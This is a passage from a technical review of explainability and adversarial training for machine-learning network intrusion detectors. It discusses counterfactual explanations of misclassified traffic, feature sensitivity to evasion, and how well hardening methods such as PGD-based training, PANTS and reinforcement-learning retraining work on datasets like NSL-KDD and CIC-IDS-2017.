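H is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and the constant α sets its weight. I equals 1 while the predicted class is wrong and 0 once it is right. Without I, further changes could still lower the penalty after the prediction is corrected, because H reaches zero only when the model is certain. With two classes, H is 0.69 at the decision boundary and still 0.11 at 90% confidence. Once I is 0, only the distance is left to minimise, so the search moves the record back towards its original values. The search is therefore likely to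 hover around the boundary, and a tester should save the correctly classified version closest to the original record.

The limits taken from the training data rule out values such as a negative duration. Marino and colleagues say these limits keep the modified record inside the domain of the data, but each limit applies to only one feature, so the record can still combine values that never occur together.

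For categorical features such as protocol and service, the search rounds the record before the switch tests its class. The record can take fractional values during the search, but the penalty stays on until the rounded version gets the correct label. Rounding has no useful gradient, but this doesn't matter because the search never needs the switch's gradient.

Marino and colleagues kept three NSL-KDD classes: normal, denial of service and probing. They trained a linear model and a multilayer perceptron, a neural network of fully connected layers, on 124,926 records and tested both on 16,557. The linear model classified 93.6% of the test records correctly (about 1,060 errors) and the perceptron 95.5% (about 745 errors).

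To explain a group of errors, they averaged the difference x₀ − x̂ over all its records. A positive average means that the original values were too high for the correct class. For normal connections that the models took for denial of service, both models gave a similar picture:

| Too high for a normal connection | Too low for a normal connection |
|---|---|
| recent connections to the same host | duration |
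| connections to the same destination address | successful logins and guest logins |
| share of connections from the same source port | operations performed as administrator |
| | share of connections to different services |
| | connections to the same destination port |

All of these misclassified connections had a duration of zero. When the search could also change categorical features, it changed the service in almost every record but never the protocol. Most of the original records had used a service labelled "private". In the opposite error, attacks classified as normal had fewer connection errors and more successful logins than the models associated with denial of service.

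Marino and colleagues conclude that the explanations match expert knowledge. Many very short connections to one host, with few logins, do resemble a flood. But the explanations also include the number of administrator operations, which has little to do with flooding, and few connections to the same port, although a flood aimed at one service should produce many. The paper also doesn't give the share of correctly classified normal connections that lasted zero seconds. If nearly all of them did, zero duration cannot by itself separate the errors from the rest.

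*Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) gives the list some independent support. It applied a different method to NSL-KDD, finding the minimum feature values that preserve a model's decision. Its example includes four of the same features: administrator operations, connections to the same host, connections to the same destination address, and the share of connections to different services. But both studies would pick up the same quirks of the 1998 test network.

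Averaging can also hide a cause. If correcting half the errors requires raising a feature by one unit and correcting the other half requires lowering it by one, the average difference is zero. A tester should look at individual records, or group similar ones, before averaging.

### From a difference to a repair

An invented example shows the remaining steps. A linear model has labelled a normal connection as denial of service, with a logit of 0.6. The table gives the smallest L2 correction in the original units, first with all features free and then with the login feature restricted to 0 or 1:

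| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Original value | All features free | Login restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to same host | 0.7 | 100 | 180 | 138 | 124 |
| Duration (seconds) | −0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Logged in | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Share to different services | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

The first answer is impossible because a user is either logged in or not. In the second, the connection count accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the logit and the duration for most of the rest. The model therefore raised the alarm mainly because one host received many connections of zero duration. The 400-second change in duration should not be taken literally, because it counts as small only relative to a standard deviation inflated by a few very long connections.

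The tester now has to find out what the traffic was. Suppose 40 false alarms share this pattern, and server logs show that 35 of them came from a monitoring program that repeatedly checks whether a website is up. The training data contain only three such connections. The likely fault is missing training data, but the same difference could have led to other repairs:

| What the tester finds | Repair |
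|---|---|
| The connection really was an attack | correct the label |
| The software computed a feature wrongly | fix the feature extraction |
| Training data contain little normal traffic of this kind | add recorded examples and retrain |
| Normal and hostile traffic have the same feature values | add a feature that separates them |

Here the tester would record monitoring traffic on several days, add most of it to the training data, and keep one day aside to measure false alarms. A model that learns to accept many short connections to one host may also accept a real flood, so the tester should measure attack detection again and repeat the search for minimal modifications on real attack flows. If smaller modifications now evade the detector, it may be safer to exempt the monitoring server outside the model.

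Marino and colleagues left the use of explanations to improve accuracy for future work, so they did not show that any diagnosis led to a better detector.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of a repair in *DeepAID*. Their method finds a normal "reference" close to an anomalous input and reports the few features that best distinguish the two. They applied it to false alarms from Kitsune that had extremely high anomaly scores. The main differences were in covariances and correlation coefficients, some of which had values around 10²⁸ where the reference had 1. A correlation coefficient can't exceed 1, so they inspected the feature-extraction code and found that it approximated these statistics. After they replaced the approximations with exact calculations, false alarms on traffic from the Mirai botnet fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to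 66,476. This was an easy case, since a simple range check on each feature would also have exposed the fault, but it is evidence that comparing an anomalous input with a nearby normal one can lead to a useful repair.

### Feature importance and feature sensitivity

A defender may also want to know, before any error occurs, which features an attacker could exploit. The usual approach ranks features by how much the detector's accuracy depends on them. Hartl and colleagues showed that such rankings can overlook features that matter for evasion. They measured feature importance in two ways for their LSTM.

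Input perturbation replaces a feature's values with random ones drawn from the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. It can create combinations absent from the training data, such as TCP flags in a UDP flow, and some of the lost accuracy comes from these combinations.

Feature dropout avoids the problem by training the model to cope with missing features. During training, each of the 15 features has a one in 15 chance of being set to zero, and an extra input marks it as missing so the model can tell a missing value from a real zero. Even with every feature present, the resulting model was slightly less accurate than one trained without dropout (99.43% against 99.65%), so Hartl and colleagues recommend using it only to measure importance.

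The two methods gave very different results:

| Feature | Accuracy lost when randomised (percentage points) | Accuracy lost when left out (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 20.7 | 0.1 |
| Packet length | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| Destination port | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Source port | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Interarrival time | 2.4 | 0 |

Only the ports contain much information that the model can't get elsewhere. Hartl and colleagues measure the overlap between two features by dividing the accuracy lost without both by the sum of the two separate losses. The highest score, 8.5, was for the protocol and the RST flag, which abruptly ends a TCP connection. Leaving out either one lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, so leaving out both must lower it by roughly 1.7. This is probably because an RST flag shows that a flow uses TCP even when the protocol is missing.

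Removing interarrival time did not measurably reduce accuracy. Yet the attacker could change only interarrival time and packet lengths, and changing both disguised about 80% of attack flows. Because the two were changed together, the experiment does not show how much timing contributed by itself.

A feature can be unimportant, in the sense that a model trained without it would do just as well, and still be exploitable. Suppose two features always have the same value in normal use and the logit is their sum. A model trained without one of them loses nothing, because it can double the weight on the other. But in the existing model, an attacker who lowers either feature by two units still lowers the logit by two. Evasion depends on how the trained model responds to changes in a feature, which Hartl and colleagues call feature sensitivity.

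They propose measuring it by the mutual information between a feature's value x and the prediction y at the same packet:

I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The result is zero if knowing the feature gives no information about the prediction. It is one bit if the detector labels half of all flows as attacks and the feature alone determines the label. By this measure, the protocol had a substantial influence on the predictions, even though a model without it was almost as accurate.

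Mutual information is an imperfect measure of what an attacker could do. It is averaged over the dataset, but Hartl and colleagues argue that attackers can choose values that are rare there. A feature that the model ignores can also score highly if it varies with one that the model uses. A more direct test would let only one feature change at a time, run the minimal-modification search, and record the size of the change it finds. For timing, that would give the smallest added delay that hides an attack when nothing else changes.

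If a detector is sensitive to features that an attacker can change, an obvious repair is to remove them. Removing packet lengths and interarrival times lowered the LSTM's per-flow accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 only from 99.7% to 99.3%. The attack then failed completely, but only because it was not allowed to change any of the remaining features. An attacker who inserts or splits packets would still have ways to alter the input.

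### Which packets decide the verdict

Removing lengths and timings had a larger effect on accuracy per packet, which fell from 99.1% to 96.7%. Hartl and colleagues infer that these features matter most in the first packets, when the detector has too little of the flow to classify it without them.

They examined this further with partial dependence plots, which show how the average score changes with one feature. To draw one for a type of attack, a tester takes all flows of that type, sets the feature to a chosen value in each, averages the scores, and repeats for other values. This works directly for features that stay constant throughout a flow, such as the destination port. On benign traffic, high destination ports tended to raise the attack score, probably because most services ordinary users contact use low ports. A defender could expect false alarms from a legitimate service on a high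 port.

Features that vary from packet to packet need a sequential version. The LSTM reads the real flow up to packet t − 1, and the tester keeps its memory h(t−1). The tester then sets feature i of packet t to a chosen value w and records the score f:

seqPDP(t, w) = average of f(h(t−1), packet t with feature i set to w)

Hartl and colleagues give an example for Slowloris, a slow-request attack similar to SlowHTTPTest. Only the first few packets could change the detector's score much, which is consistent with the early rise in its confidence. Longer gaps between packets made the traffic look more like an attack. Where that holds, an attacker who can only lengthen the gaps gains little by doing so.

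The adversarial flows often, but not always, moved in the direction expected from the plots. The plots show averages, which can hide opposite effects. If a delay lowers the score for small packets and raises it equally for large ones, the plot is flat, but the delay could still disguise a flow of small packets. The sequential plot also records the score only at the packet that changed, so it misses effects that the detector's memory carries into later scores.

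### Turning explanations into attacks

In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (IFIP Networking, 2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues cite Marino and colleagues but use explanations for the opposite purpose. Their detector is a convolutional network that reads six features from each of a flow's first ten packets. They trained it on InSDN, a dataset of attacks on centrally programmed networks, and it distinguished malicious from benign traffic almost perfectly.

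They first used SHAP, an explanation method that Maseno and colleagues also tested, to rank the features of 100 malicious flows. The fourth packet was the most informative, and packets from the seventh onwards hardly mattered. The most influential feature was the time-to-live counter. They then changed one highly ranked feature at a time, in whole-number steps, until they found the smallest change that reversed the detector's classification.

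Changing only the time-to-live of the fourth packet succeeded on 94% of 100 other malicious flows. A comparison attack that tried up to three random features succeeded on 54% of the original 100 flows, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A 54% success rate is high for an attack that chose at random from 60 combinations of packet and feature. If its attempts were independent, each had about a 23% chance of success. The procedure as described also allows changes to packets that the attacker doesn't send.

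The smallest change is more useful for diagnosing the detector than for attacking it. Most benign flows had a time-to-live of 128, a common starting value, in their fourth packet, and no malicious flow did. This looks like the fault in UNSW-NB15, where time-to-live reflected the test machines' operating systems. The sensible repair is to remove time-to-live from the inputs, as Hartl and colleagues did from the start, and then measure how accurate the detector still is.

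The verdict changed only when the counter rose well above 128, past the usual benign value. The smallest change therefore produced an unusual packet that happened to lie on the benign side of the boundary, and a tester would be wrong to treat it as typical of benign traffic.

In one detector, changing a single packet length or interarrival time never reversed the verdict. In the LSTM, changing those two features across a flow let most attacks evade detection. The two detectors differ in design, data and inputs, and the LSTM's attacker could change many packets at once. Defenders therefore can't assume that a ranking of sensitive features for one detector and one kind of attack holds for another.

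### Counterfactual explanations and their limits

Outside security, researchers call the same kind of explanation a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The explanation tells the applicant why the loan was refused and what to aim for, without revealing how the model works.

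Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that the same optimisation problem can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. The main difference is that the model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which methods for generating the two are equivalent and derive limits on how far apart their results can be.

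The corrected records of Marino and colleagues are usually counterfactuals by Freiesleben's definition. The detector mislabels the original record and labels the modified one correctly, as long as the change has not altered what the connection really is. That can be hard to check, because an unrealistic record may have no true label.

The method also needs the true label of the original record. A labelled test set supplies it, but on a live network nobody knows which benign verdicts are wrong until someone investigates. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, criticise Marino and colleagues for limiting the method to known errors. If a record is mislabelled, the search will "correct" a verdict that was right.

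There may also be more than one smallest change. Freiesleben's definition allows several equally close counterfactuals, and a slightly more distant one may be more informative. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several. But when several explanations are available, whoever reports them can pick a convenient one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that such selection can be hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure. It proposes reproducible, standardised procedures as safeguards. A tester can follow this advice by fixing the norm, scaling and permitted changes before looking at any results.

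Counterfactuals may also describe impossible traffic. Galwaduge and Samarabandu trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce realistic counterfactuals for attack flows. They show five for one flow, and the detector labelled only three of them benign. One of those three has a single forward packet, with a total forward length of 77,926 bytes but a longest forward packet of 0 bytes. Their plausibility measure compares each record with its neighbours in the data but doesn't check whether the numbers within a record are consistent.

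Their comparison of methods shows that making altered traffic look realistic can require changing more features, which makes the explanation longer. On CIC-IDS-2017, the faster version of their method changed about 31 of 49 features on average, while DiCE, another method, changed fewer than four and always reversed the verdict. On another dataset, however, DiCE succeeded for only 4% of attacks. The basic search by Wachter and colleagues almost never succeeded on any of the three datasets. Other gradient methods easily evade similar networks, so the search more likely failed because of its settings than because the detectors were robust.

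Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that a change to a feature often doesn't correspond to a single action. A loan applicant who changes jobs to raise their income also resets their length of employment. Traffic features are linked too. For example, a longer duration can lower the byte rate. They also argue that the training data alone can't determine how to compare features measured on different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation is a choice, and the earlier example with Q shows that such choices can change which feature appears responsible.

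Even a unique and realistic counterfactual describes the model's boundary, which may have little to do with what caused the traffic. In the monitoring example, the difference was in the connection count and duration, but the reason for so many short connections could be found only in the server logs. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains alarms from records of computer activity, had a related problem. Its detector flagged rare but harmless maintenance events, and the explanations correctly highlighted what was unusual about them. An analyst could take such an explanation as confirmation of an attack, or use it to recognise that the model is too sensitive.

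### Do the explanations help?

Marino and colleagues tested their explanations only against expert expectations. This check favours plausible explanations and can miss the most valuable ones. A model that relies on a fault in the dataset should produce an explanation that surprises an expert, as the impossible correlation coefficients did in Kitsune.

Better tests would measure whether analysts make more accurate decisions with the explanations, or whether repairs based on them reduce errors on new traffic, but such tests are uncommon. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found user studies in 36 of 117 papers on counterfactuals, and only 21% of the papers tested a specific method on users. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers still lack universal, objective criteria for validating explanations.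 Galwaduge and Samarabandu turned their counterfactuals into rules for filtering attacks but did not test how well the rules filtered traffic.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of explanation affected analysts' accuracy, workload and ability to judge when to trust the system. It recommends counterfactuals for experienced analysts, who can explore how changing an input affects the verdict. This gives some support for counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't validate the differences computed by Marino and colleagues.

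A diagnosis should also hold when the detector is retrained. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found widespread inconsistencies in which features appeared most important, partly because of randomness. The linear model and the perceptron agreed on NSL-KDD, which is a good sign, but they are only two models. Before choosing a repair, a tester can train the same detector several times with different random seeds and diagnose the same errors in each version. If the feature identified as the cause changes between versions, the diagnosis probably reflects one training run, and a repair based on it may not last beyond the next update.

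## Training a detector on adversarial examples

Correcting labels, fixing features and adding missing traffic can remove some of a detector's weaknesses. Others remain because the detector needs information that an attacker can change, such as packet lengths. Adversarial training addresses these by searching for changes to the training flows that worsen the model's predictions, and teaching the model to label the altered flows correctly.

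### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model weights, written θ, that give the lowest average loss on the recorded flows. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each flow:

minimise over θ: average over all (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with x + δ permitted

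Here x is a flow and y is its true label. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack described earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the flows it produces. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues credit this approach to Madry and colleagues and call it the most established strategy.

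The earlier linear detector, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, shows how the objective affects a model. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets an attacker lower its logit from 1.5 to 0.45, which raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.49. For any attack flow, the worst-case logit is

z − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

so every unit of weight on a changeable feature costs ε. A feature is worth relying on only if it separates attacks from benign traffic by more than the attacker can erase. If the attacker can't change feature 3, its weight drops out of the sum and the model can use it at no extra cost. Adversarial training therefore shifts a detector towards features that attackers can't control, provided the search respects those limits. With a neural network, training has to search for the worst case.

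### The training loop

The standard procedure is:

1. Take a batch of training flows with their true labels.
2. Search for harmful changes to these flows, using the current model.
3. Keep the true labels, so that an altered attack still counts as an attack.
4. Compute the loss on the altered flows, often together with unaltered ones, and update the weights.
5. Take the next batch and search again, using the updated model.

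A modified attack should keep its label in training only if it still works. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, give the example of an internet call whose packets arrive so late that it looks like web browsing. The altered flow may fool a classifier, but the call is unusable. Similarly, a flood of requests slowed to one a minute is no longer a flood, so training a detector to classify it as one would teach it the wrong label.

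A simpler method, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call adversarial retraining, generates one set of altered flows, adds it to the training data and retrains the model. Those examples reveal only the old model's weaknesses. Suppose a detector flags a flow when its only feature is above 0, and an attacker can lower that feature in an attack flow from 1.0 to as little as −0.5. A search that stops just past the boundary finds an example at −0.1. Retraining might move the boundary to −0.2, so the detector would catch that example but miss the same flow at −0.3, which only a new search would find.

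Retraining works with decision trees as well as neural networks, and it needs only one computationally intensive search. Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that starts with ordinary training and switches to adversarial examples for the last few epochs (passes through the training data).

### Choices inside the loop

The search in step 2 has to be strong enough to find real weaknesses. The fast gradient sign method needs little computation, but a model can learn to resist its single large step and remain vulnerable to other changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually comes closer to the worst case. The search used in training can still be weaker than the one used in testing. For example, Dyrmishi and colleagues used 5 steps to train their botnet detectors and 100 to attack them.

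A fixed budget gives the defender a clear target, such as resisting any added delay up to a certain length. If the budget is too large, some altered attacks may have the same features as benign flows, and no model can label both correctly. Examples altered just enough to cross the decision boundary avoid much of this problem, but training on each one moves the boundary only slightly. Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it changed the model's classification, citing earlier work in which stopping early did not reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

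Defenders also have to decide whether to alter benign flows in the training data. Ordinary users don't try to look like attackers, so altering only malicious flows focuses training on evasion and saves computation. However, the altered attacks then shift the decision boundary into the region of benign traffic, and only the recorded benign flows limit this shift. Altering benign flows as well limits it further and helps against an intruder who triggers false alarms to hide real ones.

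The min-max objective uses only altered flows. Adding unaltered flows helps preserve accuracy on ordinary traffic, which makes up most of what a detector processes. A common compromise is to weight the two kinds equally in the loss.

Constraints are easiest to apply when the detector reads packets. The three rules of Hartl and colleagues need only a projection after each gradient step, which adds almost no computation. With flow statistics, the search has to recalculate linked features or find a packet sequence that produces them, which can be much slower.

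Generating new adversarial examples for every batch keeps them matched to the current model. Generating them once per epoch, or in occasional rounds, lets the defender use slower and more realistic attacks, but the examples become outdated as the model learns.

### What the inner search costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step takes the same two passes, but computes the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per update therefore takes eleven times as many passes as ordinary training.

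The overall cost depends on how many flows the defender alters:

| Training method | Passes relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| One inner step, all flows altered | 2 |
| Ten inner steps, all flows altered | 11 |
| Ten inner steps, half the flows altered | 6 |
| Ten inner steps, only attacks altered, attacks 20% of the data | 3 |

Training on both the original and the altered version of every flow would raise the second figure to 12. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an average of 8 to 10 times as much computation for adversarial training as for normal training.

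Realistic attacks can take far longer to run. In the same study, PGD took 0.12 seconds per botnet example, while FENCE, an attack that respects links between traffic features, took 0.95 seconds. At those rates, altering 100,000 flows one after another would take about 3 hours with PGD and 26 with FENCE, and the defender would have to repeat the process each time the examples needed replacing. The gap was much wider for malware files, at 0.002 seconds versus 45 seconds, because the realistic attack ran each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

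### How adversarial training goes wrong

A model can overfit to the attack used in training. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by exactly ε, so the model may learn to recognise that pattern but still misclassify traffic after a smaller change to two or three features. Varying the search method, the starting point and the budget makes overfitting less likely.

The search for adversarial examples can also fail while the model remains vulnerable. If the model becomes extremely confident, the gradient of the loss can round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Fast gradient sign then leaves the flow unchanged, and PGD stays at its starting point. Training appears to have succeeded because the loss on these "adversarial" examples is low, even though a large enough delay might still hide the attack. Searching with the logit instead of the loss avoids this failure, but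 a model can also develop large gradients that point in directions that don't help the search.

False alarms are a more visible drawback. If adversarial training raised the share of benign traffic that a detector wrongly flags from 1% to 2%, false alarms would double, but overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. A defender should therefore track the false-alarm rate separately from accuracy.

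Finally, training can protect against changes that no attacker can make. If the search produces rows with contradictory values, the model gives up some accuracy to handle flows that never occur. An unconstrained search may also alter the victim's packets. By the formula for the linear detector, training on those alterations discourages the model from using features that an attacker can't change.

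### Early results with feed-forward networks

When Debicha, Dricot and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), they knew of no earlier study that had tested adversarial training as a defence for intrusion detectors. They trained a feed-forward network, which passes each record through its layers once and keeps no memory of earlier records, on NSL-KDD. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and separated normal records from attacks with 99.61% accuracy.

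With a large enough perturbation budget, the fast gradient sign method cut the accuracy to 14.13%, and two multi-step attacks, one of them PGD, cut it to 8.85%. With only two classes, an accuracy this low means the attacks reversed nearly every verdict, on normal records as well as malicious ones, so part of the drop came from false alarms.

Debicha and colleagues then trained new versions of the detector on mixtures of original and PGD examples, varying the training budget and the share of PGD examples (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Larger training budgets made the detector harder to fool, up to a point, but a strong enough attack still lowered its accuracy considerably. A larger share of PGD examples helped consistently only when the training budget was 0.7. The researchers suggest that once the model has seen enough PGD examples, more of the same kind add little. Accuracy on original examples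 fell slightly.

These results gave reasonable grounds for further work, but they provide little evidence about real evasion. Debicha and colleagues used PGD both to train and to test the hardened models, so the experiment can't show whether the models overfit to that attack. They also didn't limit the attacks to changes an intruder could make.

### Regularising each layer

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) adds more terms to the training loss. It gives each hidden layer a vulnerability score, which is the size of the change an adversarial modification causes in the layer's output, divided by the size of the original output. The loss includes each layer's score multiplied by a trainable weight, so that training should put more emphasis on the more vulnerable layer. Further terms penalise changes in the last hidden layer and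 differences between the gradients for original and altered flows.

They tested the method on UNSW-NB15 with two hidden layers, raising the budget gradually from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations over 20 epochs. The comparison included an ordinary network and an existing form of adversarial training:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
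| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Existing adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Layer-wise method | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

The new method did best in every column, but under attack it was still wrong 57% to 69% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The paper reports these error rates as attack success rates, so the figures include false alarms as well as evasions.

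The adjustable weights did not work as intended. The vulnerability score is never negative, so training can always reduce the loss by lowering the weight that multiplies it. Both weights fell from 1 to about −19. With a negative weight, the loss falls when a layer is disturbed more, which is the opposite of the stronger regularisation that Nasir and colleagues infer from the large negative values. The vulnerability scores still fell during training, probably because of the other terms in the loss. Nasir and colleagues credit adaptive regularisation with the largest single improvement, from 28.7% to 30.9% accuracy, but this explanation can't be right as given.

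The PGD attack was also weak. The budget allowed each feature to change by up to 0.3, but ten steps of 0.01 could move it at most 0.1 from its random starting point. If the gradient kept the same sign throughout, a feature would move about 0.09 on average in the harmful direction, compared with 0.3 for the single step of fast gradient sign. This probably explains why the one-step attack did more damage to both hardened models, although a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much. The true accuracy under a 0.3 budget is likely to be lower than the table shows.

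Measured training time rose from 1.2 minutes per epoch for the ordinary network to 3.3 for the layer-wise method, far less than an elevenfold increase. However, the ordinary network had hidden layers twice as wide and about three times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much longer training would take if the same network were hardened.

Nasir and colleagues also propose using the vulnerability scores to detect adversarial traffic as it arrives. But a defender can't compute the scores without the original flow, and the SHAP alarm that Maseno and colleagues tested has the same flaw.

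### Retraining against an attacker that learns

*Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The attacking program receives only the detector's score and can change a flow up to ten times. Its reward rises as the score falls, with a bonus for evasion and penalties for large changes or for triggering a separate anomaly detector.

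The hardening process is meant to repeat:

1. Train the attacker against the current detector.
2. Collect successful evasions until there are 20,000, or until a scheduled time.
3. Mix a selection of them with the original data and extra benign flows.
4. Continue training the detector at a low learning rate, so that it doesn't forget what it knew.
5. Deploy the new version only if it does better on separate test data, including adversarial examples, and keeps false alarms within limits.

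The last step is useful with any form of adversarial training, because without it a robust version that raises too many alarms could replace a working detector.

Before hardening, every detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell to zero, meaning that none of them caught any attacks. Overall accuracy stayed high because most of the traffic was benign. After hardening, the best configuration reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0000. The procedure includes tests on ordinary held-out data and against renewed attacks, and it is unclear from the abstract which test produced this score.

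The detectors had already trained on a form of adversarial example, because the malicious class in their dataset, DReLAB, consists of botnet flows that other reinforcement-learning agents had altered to evade detection. Those older examples did not protect the detectors against a new attacker, which is the weakness of training on a fixed set.

The attacker could alter all 39 features independently, by up to 0.1 in normalised units per step, so over ten steps it could move a feature across its entire range. Ioannou and colleagues acknowledge that giving the attacker exact scores, immediate feedback and unconstrained features overstates a real intruder's power. They report that when the attacker could change only a plausible subset of features, it was less efficient, but detectors still collapsed and recovered.

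Live retraining would also need correct labels. In the experiment, every altered flow started as a malicious one, so its label was known. On a real network, someone who could get harmless traffic labelled as an evasion could poison the next version of the detector and cause false alarms.

### Cheap examples and realistic traffic

Realistic adversarial examples are hard to produce, so defenders would benefit if easier feature-space changes gave the same protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether they do on botnet traffic, text and malware. In each case they hardened one model on easily produced examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with a realistic method.

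For botnets they used three parts of the CTU-13 dataset, named after the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut. The cheap method was PGD. FENCE served as the realistic one: when it changes a feature, it updates the others linked to it, so that total bytes still equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. All of FENCE's examples satisfied a set of such rules and none of PGD's did. The table gives accuracy on realistic adversarial examples, with one of the three text datasets:

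| Task | No hardening | Hardened on cheap examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Malware files | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic adversarial examples, which are easier to generate, worked as well as realistic ones for botnets, but gave partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Generating up to four times as many did not close the gap for text or malware.

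Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the changes. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets but 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent through port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. The researchers also say that the two attacks changed the flows by similar amounts, but on Neris and Virut, FENCE moved them about four times as far as PGD.

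There are reasons to be cautious about the perfect botnet scores. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, between 95.3% and 99.7%, in several places. More importantly, the scores cover only malicious flows, so a model that labelled everything as botnet traffic would also get 100%. The other published measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign flow. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can't show whether the detector labels too much traffic as malicious. On Rbot it was only 63.5% before hardening, not far above the 50% expected by chance. On Virut it fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE, so the realistic examples did more harm to ordinary detection there. FENCE also relies on gradients, so it could fail when they are uninformative. It changes features rather than the traffic itself, and Dyrmishi and colleagues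 knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered the traffic.

Jin and Apostolaki's system, PANTS, produces packet sequences. It combines a standard attack with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true and, if so, finds values that satisfy them. PANTS works as follows:

1. PGD, or a method without gradients for decision trees, proposes feature values that would fool the classifier.
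2. PANTS ranks these values by how much they contribute to the wrong verdict.
3. The solver looks for packets that match the most important value and obey every rule about valid traffic and the attacker's abilities.
4. PANTS adds the next value and asks again, dropping any value that makes the conditions impossible to satisfy.
5. It runs the resulting packets through the real feature extraction and the classifier to check that the verdict is wrong.

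The stronger of its two attackers controls one end of a connection and can delay a flow by up to 20% of its duration, add up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the existing ones. The weaker attacker sits on the network path and can only delay packets.

Jin and Apostolaki tested classifiers that identify VPN traffic, mobile applications and video quality. None was an intrusion detector or used a recurrent network. Across all combinations of task, model and attacker, PANTS found a working change for a median of 35% of flows, while Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning, found one for 20%.

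For hardening, they trained each classifier normally, generated examples against it, added these to the training data, continued training and repeated the cycle. They also kept altered flows that the model still labelled correctly, because these lie near the boundary and help to define it. On the application classifiers, with the stronger attacker, the source of the examples made a large difference:

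- PGD examples added in rounds did not make the models more robust.
- Amoeba's examples protected against Amoeba.
- PANTS's examples protected against both PANTS and Amoeba.
- Ordinary adversarial training, with new PGD examples in every iteration, also protected against both but reduced accuracy on unaltered flows.

Extra training data alone doesn't explain the benefit. Training on realistic synthetic traffic from another generator, NetShare, was at least 92% less effective at hardening three types of model than training on PANTS examples, and it did not harden the fourth.

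The paper reports an average robustness gain of 52.7% without loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly in some cases. The VPN classifiers' accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 94.0% before hardening and from 86.0% to 93.8% afterwards. A similar fall would be serious in an intrusion detector if it came from false alarms.

In both studies, training on examples that take little compute to generate sometimes protected against realistic attacks, and the training procedure may matter as well as the examples. PGD examples helped with botnets and applications when training generated new ones continually. They failed in the malware test, which added one fixed set, and in the application test that ran in rounds. Realistic examples helped in both of those tests. Neither study separated the effect of the examples from the effect of the training procedure on an intrusion detector, so a defender has to test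 the combination on their own model.

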